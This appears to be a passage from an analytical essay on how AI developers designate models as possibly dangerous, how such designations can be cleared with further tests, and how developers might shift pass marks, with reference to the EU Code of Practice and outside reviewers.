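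A fuller check can take months. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months on a single Google DeepMind safety case, with little contact with the company. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro about three months after Gemini 3 Pro, so a review of Gemini 3 Pro that started at its release and took as long would have ended at about the time Gemini 3.1 Pro came out.

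### Whether anyone can refute "cannot rule out"

No set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability. A sceptic might therefore object that nobody could refute a "cannot rule out" finding, and that a developer could use one to restrict any model indefinitely or to make its product sound powerful.

But a developer does not need to be certain to rule out a danger. In the example, an unflagged model still has a 1 in 73 chance of being dangerous, and the developer is right to leave it unguarded. The designation is a decision about safeguards, and new evidence can overturn it by bringing the probability of danger below 1 in 21.

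Suppose a flagged model takes a second test that is as accurate as the first and has independent errors. If the model fails, its probability of being dangerous drops from 1 in 3 to 1 in 17, which is still high enough to justify safeguards. If it also fails a third test of the same kind, the probability drops to about 1 in 129, and the developer can remove the safeguards.

GPT-5.3-Codex was in a similar position, with one contrary result from Irregular's CyScenarioBench. The real tests' error rates are unknown, but the example shows how a developer could accept Irregular's result and still reasonably keep the designation.

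Developers have also cleared models in practice, as OpenAI did when it placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High and GPT-6 Sol below Critical.

The objection is stronger once the tests are saturated, because no available result can clear a model until someone builds a harder test. A lack of incidents after release doesn't clear it either, since safeguards may have prevented them. A developer could answer most of this criticism by stating, when it designates a model, which results would lead it to withdraw the designation. The EU code already requires something similar when developers conclude that risk is acceptable. They must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

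### Whether developers can move the mark

Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, sees a problem of "moving goalposts" in voluntary safety frameworks. It points to Google's update to its framework before the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which also reworded the company's cyber CCL.

The worry is reasonable because a company pays for its safeguards, while other people suffer most of the harm from an attack. Suppose the company in the example bears only a tenth of that harm, so its cost ratio is 2 instead of 20. It then raises the pass mark, and the test flags only 6 of the 10 dangerous models and 5 of the 90 harmless ones. The company's own costs fall from 20 to 13, but the total cost to society rises from 38 to 85. This can happen without bad faith, because a higher pass mark does spare many harmless models.

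Developers have to change their tests as models saturate them, and some changes make a framework more cautious. For example, Google's reworded CCL is easier to reach in one respect, because it also counts the help that older AI models gave attackers. A rule change is therefore weak evidence of manipulation unless it clears a model that the old rules would have flagged.

The EU code deals with this mainly through disclosure. Signatories must write down their tiers, record how and why they change their frameworks, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming a new version. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), predicts that the code will push companies towards safer practices. The code should at least make it harder for companies to change their frameworks quietly. But companies still choose the tiers,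 and having to record changes does not stop them from making bad ones.

Having outsiders write the tests helps only partly. Irregular has supplied challenges to both Google and OpenAI, but each company decided what the scores meant. Outsiders could check more if a developer set the pass mark before testing, deposited it with an independent body, and ran each new model on both the old and new tests whenever it changed the test. Google came close with Gemini 3 Pro by publishing its scores on both the old and new challenges. Without a pass mark for either set, readers could see that the test had become harder but not whether the standard had also changed.
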